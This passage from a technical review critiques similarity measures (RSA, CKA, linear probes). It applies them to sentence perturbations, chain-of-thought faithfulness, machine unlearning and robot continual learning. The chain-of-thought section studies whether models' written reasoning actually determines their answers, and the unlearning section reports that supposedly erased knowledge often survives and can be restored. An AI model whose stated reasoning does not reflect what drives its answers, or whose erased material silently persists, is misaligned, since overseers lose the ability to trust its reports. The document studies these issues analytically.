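A high STIR score doesn't show that the shared invariances are desirable. If the reference network can't distinguish a stop sign from a billboard, a target network with the same weakness will score well.

### Counterfactual RSA

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, asked which properties of a sentence the similarity between two language models depends on. Their method, Counterfactual RSA, compares one model's response to original sentences with the other's response to altered ones:

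1. Compute the correlation distances between all original sentences in model A.
2. In model B, compute the distance from each original sentence i to the altered version of each sentence j. This gives a cross-condition matrix.
3. Remove the diagonals and calculate the Spearman correlation between the remaining entries of the two matrices.
4. Subtract the result from the ordinary RSA score for the original sentences.

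The cross-condition matrix is usually not symmetric, because the distance between original sentence 1 and altered sentence 2 can differ from the distance between original sentence 2 and altered sentence 1. The method therefore uses the entries on both sides of the diagonal.

The diagonal of model A's matrix holds zeros, the distance from each sentence to itself, while the diagonal of model B's matrix holds the distance from each sentence to its altered version. Including these entries would usually raise the score simply because an altered sentence resembles its original. The diagonal entries make up a quarter of a four-sentence matrix but only 0.13% of one with 750 sentences. Researchers should report them separately because they directly measure how far each sentence moved.

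The same method could compare a single network before and after a perturbation, using that network as both A and B. It would detect changes that ordinary RSA misses. For example, if the perturbation flips the sign of every activation, each cross-condition correlation distance becomes 2 minus the original distance. Counterfactual RSA is therefore −1, while ordinary RSA between the clean and perturbed activations remains 1.

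A harmless shift in the responses can also lower the cross-condition score. Suppose one unit responds (−2, −1, 1, 2) to four inputs and the perturbation adds 2 to every response. With squared distances and Pearson correlation, ordinary RSA is 1, but the cross-condition score is only 0.46. Subtracting each condition's mean removes the effect of a uniform shift, but not the effect of opposite shifts, as when some sentences gain a negation and others lose one.

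### What a drop in Counterfactual RSA shows

Wu and Khosla compared 16 language models using activations from the second-to-last layer, averaged over each sentence's tokens. Each test used 750 sentences and their altered versions.

| Change to model B's sentences | RSA, originals | RSA, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Logical scope ("Nobody is riding" to "A person is riding") | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Event roles, sentence structure or order of events | Not pooled | Barely changed |
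| Paraphrase with the same meaning | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Same words in random order | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Content words only, in random order | 0.47 | 0.21 |

Procrustes and linear maps, fitted on the original sentences and then held fixed, gave the same ordering of effects. Wu and Khosla suggest that the large drop for logical scope reflects how the sentence is interpreted as well as which words it contains. Their evidence is that this drop was smallest in the first layer and grew through the middle of the network.

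Differences in wording could still explain the results. Replacing "Nobody" with "A person" changes the vocabulary, while changing "The president advised the doctor" to "The doctor advised the president" changes only the word order. A useful control would replace "A person" with "Someone", which changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Wu and Khosla say that their results show sensitivity to the tested changes but don't identify a unique cause.

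The small effect of swapping event roles is also ambiguous. The models might largely ignore who advised whom, or they might represent it in a way that barely affects the distances between sentences on different topics. Averaging over tokens could weaken the effect of word order, although putting the words in random order still lowered the score sharply.

Another result in the paper suggests that RSA may miss such fine distinctions. On ordinary web text, agreement between models was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours. The overall score can stay the same while the relations among close neighbours change. A probe trained to identify who advised whom would test whether a model encodes the roles at all.

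### Clean and corrupted chains of thought

A chain of thought is the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether the answer depends on these steps. They introduced an error into one step, such as 15 × 2 = 32, and removed all later steps. They measured the percentage by which this reduced the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring alternative in the model's output scores. A reduction of 100% means the lead disappeared, and a negative value means it grew.

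They also used RSA to compare activations for the clean and corrupted chains. At each position, they took a window of three tokens from every problem, built an RDM for each condition from the correlation distances among the activations, and compared the two RDMs by Spearman correlation. They interpreted high RSA scores in later layers as a sign that the written steps had become "computationally irrelevant".

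The RSA scores come from a single layer halfway through each model. Ye and colleagues say that scores vary by less than 0.2 between layers, which is still large compared with the differences between models. The results therefore can't directly support a claim about late layers.

Their results for individual tasks allow a test of the broader claim that high RSA means irrelevant steps. Each cell lists DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B in that order:

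| Task | RSA | Fall in the correct answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.56, 0.55, 0.57 | 96%, 97%, 61% |
| Matching brackets | 0.48, 0.44, 0.42 | 8%, 1%, 12% |
| Logic puzzles | 0.18, 0.23, 0.25 | 84%, 21%, −52% |

Arithmetic has the highest RSA scores and very large falls, which is evidence against interpreting high RSA as a sign that the steps didn't matter. Under that interpretation, the rank correlation between RSA and the fall should be negative, but across all nine combinations it is +0.33.

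Within arithmetic and within the logic puzzles, models with higher RSA show a smaller fall, as predicted. However, three models would appear in this order by chance one time in six, and the arithmetic scores differ by only 0.02. RSA in these results depends mainly on the task.

### Two other explanations for high RSA

The clean and corrupted chains share most of their content. In these models, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so activations before the error are identical in both runs and RSA there is 1 by construction. After the error, the two chains still share the question, the earlier steps and the sentence template. Since the corrupted chain stops after the altered step, the error also has little later text to affect.

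RSA could also be insensitive to the error. Changing 30 eggs to 32 may hardly affect how far a problem about eggs is from one about trains, even if the error changes the model's answer. Ye and colleagues also created paraphrases as controls. If paraphrasing a step and corrupting it gave the same RSA score, RSA would not be detecting the error.

The paper also reports that RSA stayed stable beyond the "reasoning horizon", the step where corruption lowers the answer's lead most. It concludes that the models continue to track the logic without using it. The evidence for stability is that most differences were not statistically significant, which doesn't show that the scores were equal.

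On the bracket task, a probe of Gemma's activations recovered the current nesting depth with 82% accuracy, although Gemma never solved the task when it wrote out a full chain. But each step includes the depth, for example "stack depth is 2", and the probe uses activations from the end of that step, so it may only be recovering a number that has just appeared in the text.

The effect on the answer is more direct evidence, but it is also confounded. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small fall may mean the earlier steps were already sufficient. A large fall could come from the missing later steps rather than the error. Cutting the clean chain at the same point would separate these two causes. A researcher could test whether the altered activations matter by copying the clean ones into the corrupted run and seeing whether the answer recovers.

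### Deciding what the perturbation should change

A high score can be desirable for an adversarial image, because the perturbation leaves the image's meaning unchanged, but worrying for a negated sentence, because negation changes the meaning. Whether the meaning changed can't be determined from the activations alone.

| Perturbation | What a good network should do | Possible meanings of a high score |
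|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pixels | Keep the images' relations | Robustness, or a network that responds to little in the image |
| Negating half of the sentences | Move those sentences relative to the rest | Indifference to negation, or a measure that can't detect it |
| Translating every sentence into French | Keep the relations in meaning, while registering the new language | A consistent shift for all sentences, or no response to the language |
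| An error in a reasoning step | Depends on the purpose of the study | The model ignored the error, corrected it, or registered it in a way RSA misses |

In the translation example, a network could represent the change of language perfectly by shifting every sentence's activations by the same vector, and CKA and Euclidean RSA would both still be 1. Measuring the distance between each sentence's activations and those of its translation would reveal the shift, and a probe could test whether the activations identify the language.

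Researchers can disagree about how a model should respond to an error in a reasoning step. The error should change the answer if the goal is for the written reasoning to determine it, but if the goal is correct answers, the model should detect the error and keep it from affecting the answer. Researchers have to choose between these standards before they can use similarity scores to judge the model.

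Pairing two perturbations of similar size makes a score easier to interpret if one should change the network's activations and the other shouldn't. Wu and Khosla's paraphrases and scrambled sentences, which scored 0.44 and 0.22 respectively, come close to such a pair. For image classifiers, an adversarial attack on a picture of a cat could be paired with an edit that really turns the cat into a dog. A network whose activations barely change in both cases is insensitive to which animal the image shows, even if it scores well on the attack.

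## Studies that change the weights: unlearning, fine-tuning and forgetting

Further training can change a network's outputs while leaving its internal activity almost the same. A classifier might stop answering "aeroplane" because its earlier layers no longer distinguish aeroplanes, or only because its last layer no longer uses that label. The difference matters most in machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data (the forget set) while preserving what the network learned from the rest (the retained data). If only the last layer has changed, anyone with access to the weights could train a new last layer and recover the old classification.

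### Choosing the reference model

A high CKA or RSA score can mean opposite things depending on whether a researcher compares the unlearned model with the original or with a model retrained without the forget set.

| CKA of the unlearned model | On the forget set | On retained data |
|---|---|---|
| High with the original | A warning that little has changed inside | Desirable |
| High with a retrained model | Desirable | Desirable |
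| Low with both | Possible damage | Probable damage |

A retrained model is the better reference for unlearning, but only if the researcher also knows the similarity score between it and the original model. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, measured this for ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They trained one network on all ten classes and ten more networks without the aeroplane class, then computed linear CKA at the layer just before the classifier.

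| Compared with a retrained model | CKA, forget images | CKA, retained images |
|---|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| The original, before any unlearning | 0.58 | 0.92 |

On the forget images, the original model scores 0.58 and retraining scores 0.80, so a method can improve the score by 0.22. On the retained images the gap is only 0.01, and the original model's score already falls within the range of scores between retrained models (0.914 to 0.936). A high score on retained images can therefore show that a method did little damage, but not that it removed anything.

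The forget-set score can also miss a change, because CKA stays the same when the activations for all inputs shift by the same vector. On images of a single class, it therefore can't show whether that class has moved relative to the others. In a proof by Yong and colleagues, for example, two networks give identical outputs even though their activations for every forget image differ by the same vector, in a direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output. CKA would be 1 on the forget images alone and on the retained images alone. Computing CKA on both sets together would reveal the shift, as would comparing the mean activations.

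### Removing 100 ImageNet classes

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) used both references in a test that removed 100 randomly chosen classes from networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Most earlier work had removed only one or a few classes from small datasets.

Every method left the network more similar to the original model than to the retrained one. Three methods, including gradient ascent (training that increases the error on the forget set), produced networks with very low CKA with both models.

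The first result is less surprising than it sounds, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights and keeps the random effects of that training run, whereas the retrained model comes from a separate run. If a perfect method left the activations for retained images unchanged, the unlearned model would score 1 against the original on those images, but only about 0.92 against a retrained model if the CIFAR-10 figures are a guide. Nine in ten of the ImageNet classes are retained, so a comparison over all classes could favour the original even after perfect unlearning. The score between two separately retrained models would give the ceiling for an unlearned model's score against a retrained one.

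Kim and colleagues then applied each method to the final layer alone. This gave nearly the same accuracies as unlearning the whole network, and CKA between the two versions was high. They conclude that current methods mostly change the final layer. The CKA score adds little support, because it compares activations from before the final layer, and changing only that layer leaves those activations the same as in the original network. The accuracies are more informative, since they show that changing the final layer alone is enough to pass the usual tests.

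Removing random classes is also a weak test because similar classes remain in the training data. Kim and colleagues therefore proposed removing the classes most similar to those in a second dataset, such as one of bird species, and comparing activations on that dataset. A network retrained without the removed classes should differ more from the original on this second dataset. They also checked whether the activations were still useful by classifying each image in the second dataset according to its five nearest neighbours.

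The methods that stay close to the original hardly change the layer, so the evidence shows neither distortion (a change that a fitted map could undo) nor disruption (a change that it couldn't). Disruption is more likely for the three methods that score low against both references, but low CKA alone can't rule out distortion.

### Seven methods against ten retrained networks

Yong and colleagues compared seven unlearning methods with their ten retrained networks. They also trained a new linear probe on each network's activations to see whether it could still recognise aeroplanes.

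| Network | Its own accuracy on aeroplanes | CKA with retrained, forget images | CKA with retrained, retained images | Refitted probe's accuracy on aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.58 | 0.92 | 98.2% |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.80 | 0.93 | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.52 | 0.82 | 46.0% |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 0.44 | 0.75 | 49.4% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 54.2% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.09 | 0.79 | 74.7% |
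| SSD | 0% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.63 | 0.92 | 83.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.63 | 0.89 | 70.2% |

Only SSD and the two POUR methods score higher on the forget images than the untouched original, and even the best of them closes less than a quarter of the gap between 0.58 and 0.80. SCRUB trains a copy of the network to match the original's outputs on retained data and differ from them on the forget set. It succeeds by the usual measures, with 0% accuracy on aeroplanes and 99% on the other classes, but its forget-set CKA is lower than the untouched original's.

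Probe accuracy gives a very different ranking. The POUR methods are closest to retraining by CKA, but POUR-P has the highest probe accuracy of the seven methods, which puts it furthest from the retrained network's 45.1%. SCRUB is closest by probe accuracy. If the two measures agreed, CKA would correlate negatively with the gap in probe accuracy between each method and the retrained network. The rank correlation is slightly positive, at 0.32, though seven methods are too few to establish a trend.

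The disagreement makes sense because CKA on the forget images ignores how aeroplanes differ from the other classes, which is what the probe tests.

The retrained network's 45.1% also shows that unlearning shouldn't aim for zero recoverability. That network never trained on the CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, but features it learned from other images still help a probe recognise them. Training the probe for longer might have raised the figure, because Yong and colleagues used only ten passes at a low learning rate.

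Under a linear probe, Amnesiac looks closer to distortion than disruption. Its CKA with the retrained networks is only 0.09, yet the probe still classifies three quarters of the aeroplanes correctly. SCRUB looks like a partial disruption of the aeroplane label, about as large as the one retraining produces. CKA with a retrained model can't confirm either interpretation, because it doesn't measure how much of the original activity survives.

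### Early layers hardly discriminate

Yong and colleagues found clear differences between most unlearning methods only at the last of four layers. In the first three layers, the original network scored about 0.9 against a retrained network even before any unlearning, so a score of 0.9 there can't show whether unlearning worked. Only Boundary Shrink and UNSIR, which damaged the network more widely, scored much lower in the earlier layers.

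Averaging over layers would hide most of the difference. If the first three layers all score 0.9, the original averages 0.82 over the four layers and a second retrained network averages 0.875. The gap shrinks from 0.22 at the fourth layer to about 0.06 in the average.

Some of the early similarity may come from the experimental set-up, because the original and retrained CIFAR-10 networks all started from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, another set of small photographs. Networks with separate random starts might have scored lower. Similarity among the input images could also have raised the scores, as in the earlier comparisons with random networks.

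### The case for CKA as a stable measure

Yong and colleagues also tried SVCCA, which reduces each set of activations to its main components and then applies canonical correlation. In the last two layers, two retrained networks scored lower under SVCCA than under CKA, and this lower baseline made the unlearned networks look closer to retrained ones. They prefer CKA because it more reliably detects similarity between separately trained networks, as Kornblith and colleagues had found.

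This is a good reason to use CKA when the ceiling comes from retrained networks, because if two successful retrainings scored poorly against each other, a low score for an unlearned network would mean little. But a measure with a high and stable ceiling can still miss leftover information, as the probe results for POUR-P show.

### Language models before and after unlearning

Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so Xu, Yue and colleagues used the original model as the reference in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026). In their main experiments, they made Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code, and Qwen-2.5-7B unlearn mathematics problems. Some models received a single unlearning request and others up to 100 in succession. They then fine-tuned each model briefly, a step they call relearning, and measured it again.

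They computed linear CKA with the original at each layer, along with two measures based on principal component analysis (PCA):

- PCA similarity is the cosine between the first principal directions of the original and changed models. Values near −1 need care, because the sign of a principal direction is arbitrary.
- PCA shift is the movement of the mean activation, which CKA ignores, along the original model's first two principal directions. The mean PCA distance is the average length of this movement over all layers.

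After a single unlearning request, CKA and PCA similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer of Yi-6B, but the outputs changed much more. Depending on the learning rate (the size of each training step), gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points on the forget set and by 12 to 16 points on retained text, so the forgetting was mild and hardly selective. Xu and colleagues explain that a small change near the output can shift the predicted probabilities sharply while earlier layers stay intact.

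The results of 100 unlearning requests depended strongly on the learning rate. The table shows results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B, which had 78.9% accuracy on the forget set before unlearning. Relearning used the forget set itself.

| Learning rate | Forget accuracy after unlearning | Forget accuracy after relearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
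| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0% | 79.2% | 31.7 | 2.2 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

In the last two rows, accuracy is 0% after unlearning, but relearning restores it in only one. Their PCA distances already differ by a factor of four before relearning. Similarly, CKA stayed high or recovered with milder settings, but at the highest learning rate it fell close to 0 in most layers and stayed there.

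Xu and colleagues conclude that a large PCA distance predicts failed recovery under a fixed relearning procedure. The results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B support this, but no single threshold works across methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent produced a distance of 2.6, and relearning restored accuracy to 77%. Another method at a higher learning rate produced a distance of only 1.3, yet relearning restored accuracy to 44%. The distance also can't be compared between models because it is in raw activation units. Qwen3-14B, for example, recovered to 77% from a distance of 40.

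### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if relearning restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if accuracy on retained data collapses too.

| | Relearning restores forget accuracy | Relearning fails |
|---|---|---|
| Retained accuracy mostly survives | One request | The goal of unlearning |
| Retained accuracy collapses | 100 requests at a low learning rate | 100 requests at a high learning rate |

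One apparent case of irreversible forgetting came from a method that updates only the most influential weights. In one run, accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and relearning raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on retained data also fell substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The relearning was unusually weak because it used only unrelated text, whereas in the study's main experiments a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Whether forgetting counts as irreversible therefore depends on the relearning data as well as on the model.

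The single-request results show neither distortion nor disruption, since the geometry hardly changed. Reversible collapse is compatible with distortion, but Xu and colleagues did not test for it by fitting a map or a probe to the unlearned activations. Irreversible collapse, with CKA near 0 and failed relearning, points towards disruption, but it could also mean that the weights had reached a state that brief training can't repair.

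### Relearning as a test of recoverability

In a relearning test, the researcher trains the network briefly and checks whether the old outputs return. This tests recoverability through behaviour rather than activations, and it can reveal more than a linear probe because training can adjust every layer.

Relearning can also restore forget accuracy when methods that don't retrain the model fail. After 100 requests at a learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁶, Xu and colleagues tried paraphrased prompts, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to bypass a model's restrictions), five examples from the forget set, and rounding the weights to 4 bits. None of these raised forget accuracy above 0.03%, but relearning restored it to 78%.

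But the model may have learned the material again. In several runs, accuracy after relearning exceeded the original 78.9%, reaching as high as 83.8%. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning reinforced useful features. A simpler explanation is the extra training on the same text. Giving the original model the same extra training would help distinguish between these explanations.

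Relearning on other text avoids teaching the forgotten passages directly. For the same unlearned model, Xu and colleagues varied the source and amount of relearning text:

| Relearning text, relative to the forget set's size | From the forget set | From retained data | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

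Training on unrelated text restored accuracy on the forgotten abstracts and programs from 0% to 65.7%. This suggests that the forgotten material survived, but the training may mainly have repaired the model's general ability to handle language, because unlearning at similar learning rates also destroyed accuracy on retained text. A model that had never seen these abstracts and programs would probably predict much of them correctly too. Without its accuracy as a baseline, we can't tell how much of the 65.7% comes from memory.

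Yong and colleagues included this kind of baseline. They fine-tuned both unlearned and retrained image classifiers on five aeroplane images, then counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on new aeroplane images.

| Network | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
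| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not applicable |

Most of the retrained networks reached the target although they had not previously learned the class, so successful relearning alone is weak evidence that an unlearned network retained information about it. Relearning speed is better evidence. SSD and POUR-D recovered faster than any retrained network and kept more of their accuracy on other classes, which suggests that some useful information remained. That information could be in the last layer as well as in the earlier ones. Three runs per method is also a small sample.

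SCRUB's rapid recovery is not comparable, because its accuracy of 0% on the other classes suggests that the network had started calling almost every image an aeroplane. Failed relearning doesn't prove erasure either. The Amnesiac network failed to relearn aeroplanes, even though a linear probe had recognised 74.7% of them from its activations.

### Continual learning

In continual learning, a network learns tasks one after another and should keep its earlier abilities, so a high score against an earlier version of the network is usually desirable. In 2020, *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* used CKA to trace forgetting mainly to the deeper layers.

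In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting in Pi0, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot using camera images and written instructions. They trained it on four series of tasks, with half of each training batch coming from earlier tasks. The model forgot almost nothing on the original scenes, where the average drop in success rate after a task was learned ranged from −0.04 to 0.03. On altered versions of the same tasks, with changes such as new lighting, camera angles or wording, the drop was 0.16 to 0.48.

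Ruiz and colleagues used CKA to compare each task's activations just after learning with those at the end of training. On the original scenes, activations changed little in every part of the model. In the vision encoder, CKA scores on the original and altered scenes differed by at most 0.02, which was within the variation between tasks, so they describe this encoder as comparatively robust. The gap was also small in the layers that combine vision and language, but it was consistent across tasks. The action module had the largest gap and the most variation, partly because it generates movements from random noise.

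Small gaps like these aren't evidence of drift until they have been compared with the gaps between repeated training runs. We also can't infer much about behaviour from their size. Success on altered scenes often fell to almost zero after one or two further tasks, even though the gap in the vision-language layers stayed small.

Linear probes gave clearer evidence. Ruiz and colleagues trained them to predict the positions of the robot's hand and the object it was handling. A probe trained on original scenes usually failed on altered ones, while a probe trained on altered scenes did better. The transferred probe was the worst of the three in 97% of comparisons for the hand and 93% for the object. The transferred probe's median R² for the object's position was −1.32 in the vision-language layers and −3.33 in the action module, both worse than always guessing the mean.

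A probe with a negative R² can still detect something. If its predictions were perfect except for a constant error of 1.5 standard deviations, R² would be 1 − 1.5², or −1.25. Correcting each probe's average error on altered scenes would show how much of the failure comes from such an offset.

These results point to distortion between original and altered scenes. There may also be partial disruption, because the refitted probes did not fully match performance on the original scenes. Each comparison uses a single version of the model, so the results don't show that continual learning caused the distortion. To test that, a researcher could train a probe on altered scenes just after the model learns a task, then apply it unchanged to the final model and compare its performance with that of a refitted probe.
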